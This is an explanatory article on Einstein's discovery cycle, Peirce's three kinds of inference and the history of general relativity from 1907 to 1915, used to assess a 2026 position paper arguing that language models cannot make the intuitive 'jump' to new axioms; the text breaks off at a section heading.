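# Einstein's discovery cycle in the Solovine letter and its use in "LLMs can't jump"

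## The discovery cycle, three kinds of inference, and the 2026 paper

The discovery cycle is Albert Einstein's account of how scientific theories relate to experience, which he sketched with a small diagram in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine on 7 May 1952. A scientist starts from sense experience and takes an intuitive step to a few basic assumptions, or axioms, to which Einstein saw no logical route. The scientist then deduces particular statements from the axioms and checks them against experience. If the statements disagree with experience, something in the axioms has to change, and the cycle begins again. Tom Zahavy's position paper from Google DeepMind, *LLMs can't jump* (2026), uses this cycle to argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can do the deductive part of scientific work but cannot take the intuitive step.

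A household puzzle can illustrate one pass through the cycle. Someone notices that her kitchen lights dim for a second several times an evening, at irregular intervals. These dimmings are the sense experience, which the diagram marks E. One night, while she is fetching milk, it occurs to her that the refrigerator and the lights might share a circuit, and that the refrigerator's motor might draw a heavy current as it starts. The dimming alone doesn't imply this explanation, and another person might have thought of a loose wire or the neighbour's heat pump. Her guess is the intuitive step, which Zahavy calls the jump and labels J.

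She now has two assumptions, one about the wiring and one about motors. They play the part of the axioms, A, because she has not proved them and will reason from them. If they are true, the lights should dim whenever the refrigerator begins to hum, a lamp on the bedroom circuit should stay steady, and the lights should not dim on an evening when the refrigerator is unplugged. These predictions are the derived statements, S. She then unplugs the refrigerator and watches the lights, which is the verification. If the lights still dim, at least one of her assumptions is wrong or does not explain what she saw. If they stay steady, the assumptions have survived a test, though the lights may also have stayed steady because the neighbour was away that evening.

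An electrician could check her assumption about the wiring directly by opening the fuse box, but the axioms of a physical theory can seldom be checked that way. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, rests on two axioms: the laws of physics are the same for all observers who move at constant velocity, and so is the speed of light in a vacuum, *c*. Physicists can't inspect all observers, so they derive narrower statements from the axioms and test those by measurement. For example, the axioms imply that a clock moving at speed *v* past a row of synchronised clocks records less time than they do, by the factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At six-tenths of the speed of light the factor is 0.8, so the moving clock advances eight hours while the others advance ten. Physicists have since confirmed this effect with fast particles and with atomic clocks on aircraft, and such results support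 the axioms.

Einstein had known Solovine for half a century when he wrote the letter. Solovine (1875–1958), who came from Iași in Romania, was studying philosophy in Bern when he answered a newspaper advertisement in which Einstein offered private lessons in mathematics and physics. They gave up the lessons because they found it more interesting to discuss the problems of physics, and Solovine proposed that they read and debate great authors together. Conrad Habicht, a mathematician, soon joined them, and in 1902 the three founded the Olympia Academy. They read David Hume, Ernst Mach and Henri Poincaré, among others, all three of whom had written on how far science can rest on observation alone. Solovine later became Einstein's French translator, and they wrote to each other until Einstein died in 1955. Einstein was explaining the cycle privately to an old friend trained in philosophy, and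 he did not present it there as a finished theory of method.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

To turn the sketch into a claim about AI, Zahavy classified the reasoning each step requires, using categories from the American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). Philosophers since Aristotle had divided inference into deduction and induction, and Peirce added abduction. He described all three as rearrangements of the same three statements: a rule, a case that falls under the rule, and a result. In a kitchen, for example, the rule might be that the lights dim whenever the refrigerator's motor starts, the case that the motor has just started, and the result that the lights have dimmed.

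| Inference | From | To | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result | The motor always dims the lights, and it has just started; so the lights have dimmed. |
| Induction | Cases and results | Rule | Forty times the motor started and the lights dimmed; so the motor always dims the lights. |
| Abduction | Rule and result | Case | The motor always dims the lights, and the lights have dimmed; so the motor has probably just started. |

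Of the three kinds of inference, only deduction guarantees its conclusion, and only if its premises are true. Someone who reasons correctly from a false rule can still reach a false result. The conclusion also adds nothing that the premises did not already imply. A deduction can surprise the person who makes it, as the slow clock surprised physicists in 1905, but it cannot supply its own premises.

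Induction goes beyond its premises, because observations of forty occasions do not include the forty-first. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, a news report on the paper, gives the classic example of a person who has seen a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Europeans believed this until Dutch sailors found black swans in Western Australia in 1697.

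Abduction is riskier still. The rule is that the motor dims the lights, but other things could dim them too. The last row of the table would be a fallacy if it were meant as a deduction, but it is a sensible guess about what has just happened in the kitchen, and people make such guesses all the time.

Zahavy restates the scheme in programming terms. The rule is a function, the case is its input, and the result is its output. Deduction is then like running the code, and induction is like writing a function that passes a given set of tests. By the same analogy, abduction would mean inferring the input from a known function and its output.

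That fits the table but not Einstein, who had no function to work back from. Axioms are rules, and the question is where a new rule comes from. Zahavy allows for this by defining abduction as inferring a case "(or a new Rule)" to explain a surprising result. The woman in the kitchen inferred a case if she already knew that her refrigerator dims the lights and concluded that it had switched on. She inferred a new rule, which is harder, if she had never connected the two and had to suppose the shared circuit. Even then, she already had words for the things she was putting together. According to The Decoder, Zahavy grants that language models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does in matching symptoms to a disease, but denies that they can invent a cause for which language has no template yet.

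Peirce himself later gave abduction a form that covers new rules as well as new cases. In his 1903 lectures at Harvard he set it out in roughly these steps:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, F.
2. If a hypothesis H were true, F would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that H is true.

The dimming lights are surprising, but they would be expected if the refrigerator shared their circuit, so there is reason to suspect that it does. Peirce chose the word "suspect" because this pattern of inference gives someone a reason to pursue a hypothesis, here by unplugging the refrigerator for an evening, but doesn't prove it. Many hypotheses pass the same test. A loose wire would also explain the dimming, and so would something as implausible as a poltergeist. Peirce advised starting with a hypothesis that is easy to test, other things being equal.

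The pattern has another limit that bears directly on the jump. H already appears in the second step, so the pattern describes how a person judges that an idea is worth following up but doesn't explain how she came up with it. Later writers have used "abduction" for both making hypotheses and choosing the best explanation among those available. Zahavy also uses it both ways, defining it in his abstract as "the generation of novel explanatory hypotheses" and later describing it as inference to the best explanation. A system might be good at one and poor at the other, so anyone testing whether AI can perform abduction needs to specify which ability they are measuring.

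In his later work, Peirce treated the three inferences as successive stages of an inquiry. Abduction proposes a hypothesis, deduction derives its consequences, and induction tests them against the facts. These stages closely match Einstein's loop, with abduction leading from E to A, deduction from A to S, and induction from S back to E. This match is an interpretation, since Einstein wrote to Solovine about intuition and did not mention Peirce or abduction. It was Zahavy who identified the jump with abduction. Unlike Peirce, Zahavy treats induction in his paper mainly as a rival account of how scientists get from E to A, in which they find axioms by extracting patterns from data. He rejects that account for general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

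### Language models and the thesis of the paper

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained chiefly to predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The prediction error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If the passage is "the apple fell to the" and the next word is "ground", a probability of 0.5 for "ground" gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11. A training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical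 problems. Many current models also take in images and operate software.

Learning of this kind needs an error to reduce. As The Decoder explains the argument, a system that detects no gap between prediction and outcome has nothing to learn from, and Zahavy holds that Einstein was in that position because Newton's theory of gravity agreed with almost every measurement. But an LLM's training reduces the error in predicting the next token, which is different from the error between Newton's predictions and the observed motions of bodies. A model can therefore still have plenty to learn about physicists' writings, including their doubts about Newton, even when astronomical measurements show almost no error in his predictions.

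Zahavy argues that a modern LLM could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, but that it is "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that produced them. He attributes this to a lack of sensory grounding and proposes that world models might provide it. World models are learned simulators in which an AI system could act and observe the consequences.

"Structurally" makes this a strong claim, because it means that the nature of an LLM rules out the jump, not just that present models fail at it. Zahavy supports the claim with an argument from history. He calls general relativity a "computational case study", but he reports no experiment in which a model tried to find the theory or any part of it. This is normal for position papers, which argue for a point of view and which machine-learning conferences accept alongside reports of new results.

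Zahavy dated the manuscript 27 January 2026. The next day he deposited it in the PhilSci-Archive, the University of Pittsburgh's preprint server for the philosophy of science, which credits him alone. The paper then appeared at the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, in Seoul from 6 to 11 July 2026. ICML lists it as *Position: LLMs can't jump*, with the same abstract as in January. It was one of six position papers in the programme that Google (2026) published for the conference, and its poster session was on the evening of 9 July.

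Some listings of the conference version name Oliver Nash as a second author, but Google names only Zahavy. In a note at the end of the January text, Zahavy recalls that he began thinking about the subject around 2020, after reading the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that relativity owed more to logic than to new measurements. The ideas came together in 2024, while he was working on AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. He kept a running document on computational creativity. Nash, a colleague, noticed a comment in it about Penrose and supplied a detailed timeline and historical context.

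In the same note, Zahavy explains that he has a first degree in physics and electrical engineering and a research career in AI. He does not call himself a physicist, and he says he offers no new reading of Einstein's theories or their history. He used Gemini, Google's language model, to rephrase parts of the text. The picture of Einstein's diagram on the first page is an AI-generated reconstruction, and according to its caption, the image generator hallucinated the symbols for the axioms. For the history of general relativity, Zahavy follows the philosopher of science John Norton, who divides Einstein's development of the theory from 1907 to 1915 into three phases.

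## 1907 to 1915: how Einstein reached general relativity

Einstein began to look for a new theory of gravity in the autumn of 1907, while he was a patent examiner in Bern. The physicist Johannes Stark had commissioned him to write a review of special relativity, and he checked whether each branch of physics could fit the theory. Electrodynamics fitted as it stood and mechanics needed only some adjustment, but gravity did not fit. In Newton's theory the Sun pulls on the Earth instantly, whereas under special relativity no influence can travel faster than light.

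### The evidence in 1907

Physicists had known since Galileo and Newton that all bodies fall with the same acceleration if air doesn't hold them back. Newton's mechanics leaves this unexplained, because it uses mass in two ways. Inertial mass measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, and gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. In a field of strength *g*,

acceleration = (gravitational mass ÷ inertial mass) × *g*.

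Lead and wood fall at the same rate only if the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass is the same for both, and nothing in Newton's theory requires that.

Zahavy gives the precision of successive tests of the equality of gravitational and inertial mass as one part in a thousand for Newton's pendulums, one in ten million for Laplace and one in a billion for the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös. Eötvös attached bodies of different materials to the ends of a horizontal rod and hung the rod from a thin wire. Gravity pulls each body in proportion to its gravitational mass, while the Earth's rotation tends to throw it outward in proportion to its inertial mass. If the ratio of the two masses differed between the materials, the rod would turn slightly, and it would turn the other way after Eötvös rotated the apparatus by half a turn. He found no effect. He did his most precise work between 1906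 and 1909; by 1907 he had published a test accurate to about one part in twenty million. Einstein recalled in 1933 that he had probably not heard of these experiments when he started, but had not seriously doubted that the two masses were equal.

Newton's theory fit Mercury's orbit less well. A planet's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion is the point nearest the Sun. The pull of the other planets turns Mercury's ellipse by more than 500 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that the perihelion was advancing faster than this pull could explain. Later astronomers put the excess at about 43 arcseconds per century, or one degree in more than 8,000 years.

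Le Verrier had already predicted Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and he now proposed an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer named Lescarbault reported seeing it cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited him and believed him, and Napoleon III awarded Lescarbault the Légion d'honneur in 1860, according to the University of Seville's *Einstein and the perihelion of Mercury*. The supposed planet became known as Vulcan, but nobody could find it again. Others suggested dust near the Sun, but a careful search found no evidence of it, according to Berkeley Lab's *Precession of the perihelion of Mercury*. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed a small change to Newton's inverse-square law. Zahavy's account, in which scientists attributed the anomaly to Vulcan and did not question Newton, therefore fits the 1860s better than 1907.

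On 24 December 1907, Einstein told Conrad Habicht, his friend from the Olympia Academy, that he was working on a relativistic treatment of gravitation. He hoped it would account for "the still unexplained secular changes in the perihelion of Mercury" (Einstein, 1907), where "secular" means slow and cumulative.

### The falling observer and the accelerated box

Einstein first tried to rewrite Newton's law of gravity so that it obeyed special relativity. In the resulting theory, a body's downward acceleration depended on its sideways speed and its internal energy, so a ball thrown horizontally would fall at a slightly different rate from one that was dropped. Norton (2020) explains in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* that Einstein gave up this theory because it contradicted the old observation that all bodies fall alike.

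He then made that observation his starting point. Someone who falls from a roof does not feel her own weight, and if she lets go of her keys, they fall beside her. If she looks only at things close by, she could say that she is at rest and there is no gravity. Einstein later called this the happiest thought of his life. The idea depends on all objects falling at the same rate. If iron fell faster than wood, she could detect gravity by releasing a piece of each.

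In the reverse situation, something pulls a closed box upward, far from any star, so that its speed increases by 9.8 metres per second every second. The floor presses against the feet of a woman inside. When she releases a coin and a feather, the floor reaches both at the same moment, so to her they seem to fall together, as they would in an airless room on Earth.

Newton could have accepted that objects fall in the same way in a uniformly accelerating system as in one at rest in a uniform gravitational field. In 1907 Einstein went further and assumed that all physical processes, including the behaviour of light and clocks, are the same in both systems. This is the equivalence principle, which he then called only an "assumption". His illustration of it with physicists who wake in a box after being drugged comes from a 1913 paper. He valued the assumption because he could use physics he already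 knew to work out what happens in an accelerating system, then apply the result to gravity. The Earth's field is not quite uniform, so two coins dropped side by side drift together as they fall towards the Earth's centre. In real fields, the equivalence therefore holds only in regions small enough for such differences to be negligible.

A short derivation gives the effect of gravity on the frequency of light. Suppose a lamp on the floor of the accelerated box sends light to a detector on the ceiling, a height *h* above it.

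1. The light takes a time of about *h*/*c* to reach the ceiling.
2. In that time the ceiling gains a speed *v* = *gh*/*c*, compared with the lamp's speed when the light left it.
3. A detector that moves away from a source at a low speed *v* receives a frequency lower by the fraction *v*/*c*. This is the Doppler effect, which also lowers the pitch of a departing siren.
4. The frequency therefore drops by the fraction *gh*/*c*².

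By the equivalence principle, light that climbs a tower on Earth must lose the same fraction, although neither the lamp nor the detector is moving. For a height of 22.5 metres the fraction is 9.81 × 22.5 ÷ (3.00 × 10⁸)², or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. No wave crests disappear on the way up, so a clock at the bottom of the tower must tick more slowly than one at the top. It falls behind by about eight millionths of a second in a century.

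Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured the shift over this height at Harvard in 1960 using gamma rays from iron-57. Their result agreed with the prediction to within about 10 per cent. According to course notes from Michigan State University, these rays have a frequency spread of about one part in 10¹², so Pound and Rebka had to detect a shift about 400 times smaller than the spread.

### Half the bending of starlight

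If clocks run at different rates at different heights, the speed of light also varies from place to place when someone measures it against a single common time. Light travels more slowly near the Sun by this measure. The side of a wavefront nearer the Sun lags behind, and the ray turns towards the Sun, much as a row of marchers wheels round when those at one end shorten their steps. Einstein (1911), in *On the Influence of Gravitation on the Propagation of Light*, worked out the angle and pointed out that astronomers could test it. For a ray that passes at a distance *D* from the Sun's centre, the angle in radians is

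2*GM*/(*c*²*D*),

where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant and *M* is the Sun's mass. A star seen right at the Sun's edge during an eclipse should appear about 0.83 arcseconds out of place.

The final theory doubles this deflection. Einstein's 1911 calculation included the Sun's effect on time but assumed that the space around the Sun is Euclidean. In general relativity, that space is also curved, and its curvature bends the light by the same amount again. Einstein could not have learned this from the box, because space inside a uniformly accelerated box is flat.

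Early in 1912, Einstein kept the flat space in a fuller theory, in which the varying speed of light *c* replaces Newton's gravitational potential. In the box, *c* increases steadily with height. Einstein now let it vary in any way from point to point and wrote an equation, closely modelled on Newton's, for how matter determines it. Within a month he found a fault in the theory. It implied that if several masses were fixed to a rigid, weightless frame, their attractions for one another would not cancel, and the whole assembly would start moving by itself.

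Einstein had to count the energy of the gravitational field as a source of gravity to restore the balance of forces. But the corrected equation no longer allowed *c* to increase steadily with height, as the equivalence principle required for the box, so he reluctantly restricted the principle to infinitely small regions. Norton points out that Einstein, despite his later praise of the principle, compromised on it as soon as it conflicted with the conservation of momentum.

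### Grossmann, curvature and the *Entwurf*

A rotating disc suggested to Einstein that he would also have to abandon flat space. According to special relativity, measuring rods laid along the rim contract but rods laid along a radius do not, so the circumference divided by the diameter is no longer π. Einstein needed the mathematics of curved spaces, and after he moved back to Zurich in the summer of 1912, he got it from Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate who was now a mathematics professor.

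He now described gravity by the metric tensor, *g*ᵢₖ, a set of ten independent numbers at each point of space and time. They convert differences in coordinates into measurable intervals, *ds*, by the formula

*ds*² = Σ *g*ᵢₖ *dx*ᵢ *dx*ₖ,

in which *i* and *k* run over the three dimensions of space and one of time. In flat spacetime this is Pythagoras's theorem with a minus sign between the time part and the space part. What Einstein still lacked were field equations, which would determine the ten numbers from the matter present. They had to agree with Newton when gravity is weak and to conserve energy and momentum. He also wanted them to be generally covariant, meaning that they keep the same form whatever coordinates a physicist chooses.

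Einstein's working notes survive in the 96-page Zurich Notebook, described in *Einstein's 1912-1913 struggles with Gravitation Theory* (2012). On one page, under the heading "Grossmann", he wrote down the Ricci tensor, which is derived from the Riemann tensor, the full measure of curvature. He split the Ricci tensor in two and labelled one part "probable gravitation tensor". On 4 November 1915 he published equations built on that part. In *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, Straumann (2011) judges that Einstein came "within a hair's breadth" of the final theory late in 1912.

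Zahavy blames a "fatal error", Grossmann's conclusion that the curvature equations did not reduce to Newton's law. This conclusion came from the mistaken assumption about static fields, that the space around a body at rest stays flat. If space is flat, the Ricci equations for empty space allow *c* to change only at a steady rate in one direction, as in the box, which rules out a field that weakens with distance from the Sun.

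Norton thinks this assumption started the trouble but was not its only cause. In *Arch and scaffold*, the historians of science Janssen and Renn (2015) identify another. Generally covariant equations contain extra terms with no counterpart in Newton's theory. Physicists today remove them by choosing coordinates that suit each problem, but Einstein made one such choice a permanent part of the theory. He then found that the shortened equations failed in rotating coordinates, where he needed them to hold in order to treat centrifugal force as a kind of gravity.

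He turned back to physics for a substitute. In June 1913 he and Grossmann published the *Entwurf*, or "outline", theory. Its field equations start from the term that reproduces Newton's law and add the terms that energy and momentum conservation require, as in Einstein's 1912 repair. They hold only in a limited class of coordinate systems. Einstein accepted this limitation after August, when he found what is now called the hole argument, which seemed to prove that generally covariant equations could never determine the gravitational field in a region without matter. The equivalence principle held even less well than in 1912, since uniform acceleration does not produce any gravitational field that satisfies the *Entwurf* equations.

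### Mercury in 1913

Einstein tried the new equations on Mercury at once. His friend Michele Besso visited him in Zurich in June 1913, and together they filled some fifty pages with calculations. Janssen and Renn (2021) have published and annotated parts of the manuscript in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*. Einstein first arrived at 1,821 arcseconds per century, more than three times the effect of all the other planets, and wrote "independently checked" beside it. They had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, the answer was a hundred times too large. The equations actually gave 18 arcseconds, less than half of the unexplained 43.

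They looked for other effects that might account for the rest. The Sun's rotation contributed far too little, and in the wrong direction. BioEd Online's *Einstein was no lone genius* reports that Besso later found that a rival theory by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström gave 7 arcseconds in the wrong direction. Einstein did not publish the 18-arcsecond result, and he kept working on the *Entwurf* theory for two more years.

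In the same notes he checked whether the equations held in rotating coordinates. He made mistakes with a factor of two and a minus sign, got the answer he wanted and wrote "is correct" next to it. A correct calculation gives only three quarters of the term he needed.

### November 1915

He repeated that check in September 1915 and saw that the theory failed it. In October he found that his argument for the uniqueness of the *Entwurf* equations was also faulty. By then he was competing with the mathematician David Hilbert, who had heard him lecture on the theory in Göttingen that summer and was looking for field equations himself. Einstein submitted four short papers to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on successive Thursdays.

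| Date | What Einstein did |
|---|---|
| 4 November | Returned to the curvature equations of the notebook, which hold in a broad class of coordinates |
| 11 November | Made them generally covariant by assuming that all matter is electromagnetic in nature |
| 18 November | Derived Mercury's 43 arcseconds and doubled the predicted bending of light |
| 25 November | Dropped the assumption about matter and added a missing term to the equations |

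The Mercury paper contains a formula for the advance of the perihelion in one orbit, in radians:

24π³*a*² / [*T*²*c*²(1 − *e*²)].

Here *a* is half the length of the ellipse, *T* is the time for one orbit, and *e* measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle. For Mercury, the formula gives about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. Einstein gave the observed excess as 45 ± 5. He told a colleague years later that the result had given him heart palpitations. Hilbert wrote to congratulate him on the speed of his calculation, and Einstein did not mention that he had already worked on the same problem with Besso.

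The calculation also exposed the error about static fields. To find the Sun's field, Einstein had to let the spatial parts of the metric vary, and he saw that the theory still agreed with Newton's. According to Janssen and Renn, this removed an obstacle to the term he added a week later.

The final equations, in the form now usual, are

*R*ᵢₖ − ½ *g*ᵢₖ*R* = −κ*T*ᵢₖ.

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime. *R*ᵢₖ is the Ricci tensor, which depends on the metric and on how it changes from point to point, and *R* is a single number formed from *R*ᵢₖ. On the right, *T*ᵢₖ lists the density and flow of energy and momentum, including pressure, and κ is a constant proportional to Newton's *G*. The ten equations, one for each component of the metric, relate this curvature to the matter and energy present. Einstein put the extra term on the right side and wrote *R*ᵢₖ = −κ(*T*ᵢₖ − ½ *g*ᵢₖ*T*),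 where *T* is a single number formed from *T*ᵢₖ. The two versions are equivalent. Where there is no matter, both reduce to *R*ᵢₖ = 0, the condition he had already used for the space around the Sun, so the change did not affect his result for Mercury.

The prediction for starlight could be tested only during an eclipse. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to Crimea to measure the bending in August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. If he had succeeded, he would have found about twice the bending Einstein then predicted. British astronomers photographed the eclipse of 29 May 1919 from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe, where Arthur Eddington led the observations. The best Sobral plates gave 1.98 arcseconds at the Sun's edge and the Príncipe plates 1.61, compared with general relativity's prediction of about 1.75. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93,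 close to Einstein's earlier prediction, but the astronomers discounted it because its images were out of focus. The Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured those plates in the late 1970s and got 1.55.

### How much the data mattered

The anomaly in Mercury's orbit is evidence against Zahavy's claim that Einstein had no "error signal" to work from. The anomaly was small, but Einstein named it as a target within weeks of his first idea and calculated it as soon as he had field equations to try. On 28 November 1915 he told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that one of his reasons for abandoning the *Entwurf* theory was its result of 18 arcseconds for Mercury.

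Even so, Mercury did not lead him to the new equations. He had known since 1913 that his earlier theory gave only 18 arcseconds, and he had kept it anyway. Janssen and Renn consider that reasonable, since explaining only part of an anomaly was disappointing but did not refute the theory. If it had really predicted 1,800, it would have been refuted. Einstein played down such tests in old age. On 12 May 1952, five days after his letter to Solovine, he wrote to the physicist Max Born that the equations would be convincing even if light did not bend and Mercury's perihelion did not move. He complained that people are "mostly deaf to the strongest arguments" and overrate the accuracy of measurements.

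Equal fall influenced Einstein far more than Mercury did. Newton's theory agreed with it but treated it as a coincidence. It was an error signal for Einstein's own first theory, which he discarded because of it, and it then became the basis of the equivalence principle. Norton allows for "some empirical guidance" and considers equal fall perhaps the most significant part of it. But he contrasts general relativity with Einstein's discoveries of 1905, for which he thinks recent measurements contained most of the answer. Giovanelli, in *Like Thermodynamics before Boltzmann*, finds a general strategy in Einstein's work that fits this case. Einstein would turn a well-established fact into a principle and use it to rule out most possible theories before trying to construct one.

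### Physical reasoning or mathematical search

Einstein wrote to the physicist Louis de Broglie in 1954 that the gravitational equations "could only be found by a purely formal principle", namely general covariance. Janssen and Renn call such statements highly misleading as history. They think Einstein was justifying the purely mathematical method he was then using to search for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism.

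In Janssen and Renn's reconstruction, Einstein kept most of the *Entwurf* theory in 1915 and replaced one part. He had defined the gravitational field by analogy with the electric field, as the rate at which the metric changes from place to place. In the paper of 4 November he called this definition a "fateful prejudice" and replaced it with a combination of three such rates, the Christoffel symbols, which mathematicians already used for curved spaces. When he put the new definition into the old framework, he recovered the curvature equations from the notebook. Janssen and Renn compare the *Entwurf* theory to the scaffold on which a builder sets the stones of an arch.

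In 2000, Norton argued for something closer to Einstein's own version, in which Einstein returned to the Riemann tensor for its mathematical properties and then fitted the physics to it. In a later paper, Norton gives more weight to physics, especially energy and momentum conservation, which Einstein used to find his equations in 1912 and again in 1913. Janssen and Renn concede that no surviving document settles which step came first in the autumn of 1915. Einstein needed both the mathematics and the physics, because the link to the Riemann tensor made the equations hold in enough coordinate systems, and the physical framework ensured that they conserved energy and momentum.

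## 1918 to 1949: Einstein's earlier accounts of how theories are made

Einstein had published every part of the discovery cycle by the end of 1919, more than thirty years before he drew it for Solovine. He had discussed the philosophy of science since the days of the Olympia Academy, but he began to write about it at length only after he had finished general relativity. The *Introduction to Volume 7* of the *Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* gives one reason. Many physicists found the theory too speculative for the little evidence it had, and Einstein wanted to defend his way of working, so his essays on method are partly advocacy.

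### The cycle in print by 1919

In *Principles of Theoretical Physics*, his inaugural address to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, Einstein (1914) divided the theorist's work into discovering general principles and then deducing their consequences. School prepares the theorist well for the deduction, but nobody can teach him a method for finding the principles. He has to notice, in large collections of facts, general features that he can state precisely. Einstein's example was the behaviour of heat radiation and of molecules at low temperatures. Max Planck's quantum hypothesis agreed with the measurements but contradicted the existing mechanics, and nobody had found principles to replace that mechanics, so Einstein compared his colleagues to astronomers before Newton.

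Einstein was blunter in *Principles of Research*, a speech for Planck's sixtieth birthday in 1918. "There is no logical path to these laws," he said, and only intuition based on a "sympathetic understanding of experience" can reach them. He thought physicists should then be able to build their picture of the world from the laws by pure deduction.

Einstein (1919) described the whole cycle in *Induction and Deduction in Physics*, a short article for the Christmas Day issue of the *Berliner Tageblatt*. A scientist intuitively grasps what is essential in a large body of facts, postulates one or more basic laws (which Einstein also called axioms), and tests their consequences. A single conflicting fact can show that the theory is wrong, but agreement never proves it true, because a later observation may contradict it.

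Einstein contrasted this with the inductive picture of science, in which researchers group facts into laws and then group those laws into more general ones. He objected that a researcher without preconceptions would not know which facts to pick. Galileo found the law of falling bodies only because he already supposed that air resistance complicates what we see, and so focused on cases where it hardly matters. Someone who gave equal weight to stones, leaves and feathers would conclude that heavy things fall faster.

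### Free inventions that answer to experience

In the 1920s and 1930s Einstein often called axioms free creations or inventions of the human mind. In *Geometry and Experience*, Einstein (1921) explained the idea with the axiom that exactly one straight line passes through any two points. Mathematicians once regarded this as a self-evident truth about real lines. On the modern view, which Einstein shared, it is a formal rule that helps define the words "point" and "line". Theorems deduced from such rules are certain, but they are not about anything in the world. To turn geometry into physics, someone has to add the claim that solid rods behave like the lines in Euclid's theorems. Measurement can then show that the geometry and this claim, taken together, are wrong.

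In 1933 he applied the same idea to the basic laws of physics in his Herbert Spencer lecture at Oxford, published as *On the Method of Theoretical Physics* (Einstein, 1934). He called these laws "free inventions of the human intellect", but also said that all knowledge of reality starts from experience and ends in it. The two statements are compatible because by "free" he meant that no logical rule leads from observations to axioms. Experience may still suggest an axiom, as the dimming lights suggested a shared circuit. Once a physicist has chosen her axioms, she cannot choose what they imply or what the instruments show.

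Einstein (1936), in *Physics and Reality*, extended this freedom to everyday thought. He argued that even the concept of a physical object is a free creation that people use to order recurring sense impressions. In his account, science begins with concepts close to experience, then invents a smaller set from which it can deduce them, then a smaller set still. Einstein objected to calling these layers degrees of abstraction, as a follower of the inductive view might, as if each were an extract of the one below. He compared the relation between a concept and sense experience to that between a cloakroom number and an overcoat, rather than that between soup and beef. Nobody could work out the number by studying the coat, but the number is useful only if it brings back the right coat.

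He added that people connect elementary concepts with experiences by intuition too, and that logic can't capture this connection. On this account, a theorist needs intuition to choose the axioms, and anyone who tests the theory needs it to recognise an experience as an instance of a concept.

### Several theories for the same facts

If logic does not lead from facts to axioms, several sets of axioms may fit the same facts. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Suppose that a ball rolling down a slope has covered 1, 4 and 9 units of distance after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The obvious law is *d* = *t*², but so far

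*d* = *t*² + *k*(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3)

fits equally well for any number *k*, because the added term is zero at all three times. If *k* is 1, the ball should have covered 22 units after four seconds, whereas the simple law gives 16. A fourth measurement can settle that, but someone could then add a term that is zero at all four times. Experience can go on eliminating rivals without ever leaving only one. In the 1919 article Einstein concluded that when two theories both fit the known facts, only the researcher's "intuitive eye" can choose between them. He thought this explained why well-informed scientists could passionately support opposing theories.

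Physicists also have some choice about which hypothesis to reject when a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Einstein's Philosophy of Science* traces Einstein's thinking on this to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, whose German translator, Friedrich Adler, was Einstein's neighbour in Zurich from 1909. Duhem argued that an experiment tests a group of hypotheses together. In *Geometry and Experience* Einstein wrote this as a sum, *G* + *P*, where *G* is geometry and *P* is the rest of physics. If surveyors measure a circle with metal rods and find that its circumference is 3.10 times its diameter, they can either give up Euclid's geometry for that surface or keep it and suppose that heat has lengthened the rods near the rim.

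Henri Poincaré had concluded that physicists would always keep Euclidean geometry, because it is the simplest, and adjust their physics instead. Einstein thought him right in principle, since a finished physics would have to explain measuring rods and clocks from its basic laws rather than take them for granted. But no such physics existed, so for the time being he treated rods as the standard that gives geometry its physical meaning. Physicists can then test by measurement whether space is Euclidean. Einstein said that without this view he could not have drawn his conclusion about curved space from the rotating disc.

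He also thought that underdetermination rarely troubles physicists in practice. In the 1918 speech he said that at any given time one theory had always proved decidedly better than its rivals, and he borrowed Leibniz's phrase "pre-established harmony" for this. In 1936 he compared the theorist to someone solving a well-designed word puzzle, who may propose any word although only one fits the whole puzzle. He considered it "a matter of faith" that nature is such a puzzle, and thought the successes of science encouraged that faith.

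The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another explanation, that physicists agree because they had the same training. It infers this from a 1917 letter in which Einstein told the philosopher Moritz Schlick that two peoples who developed physics independently might invent vastly different concepts for the same sense impressions. The inference fits the letter better than it fits his 1918 speech, in which he attributed the order physicists find to the world of experience and not to any individual mind.

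Einstein usually illustrated underdetermination with Newton's theory of gravity and his own, which start from different principles but agree with most of the same measurements. This example doesn't establish the general thesis, because the two theories make different predictions about Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight, and observations have favored Einstein's. But it does show that the measurements supporting Newton's theory for two centuries did not imply his axioms.

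### Two tests of a theory

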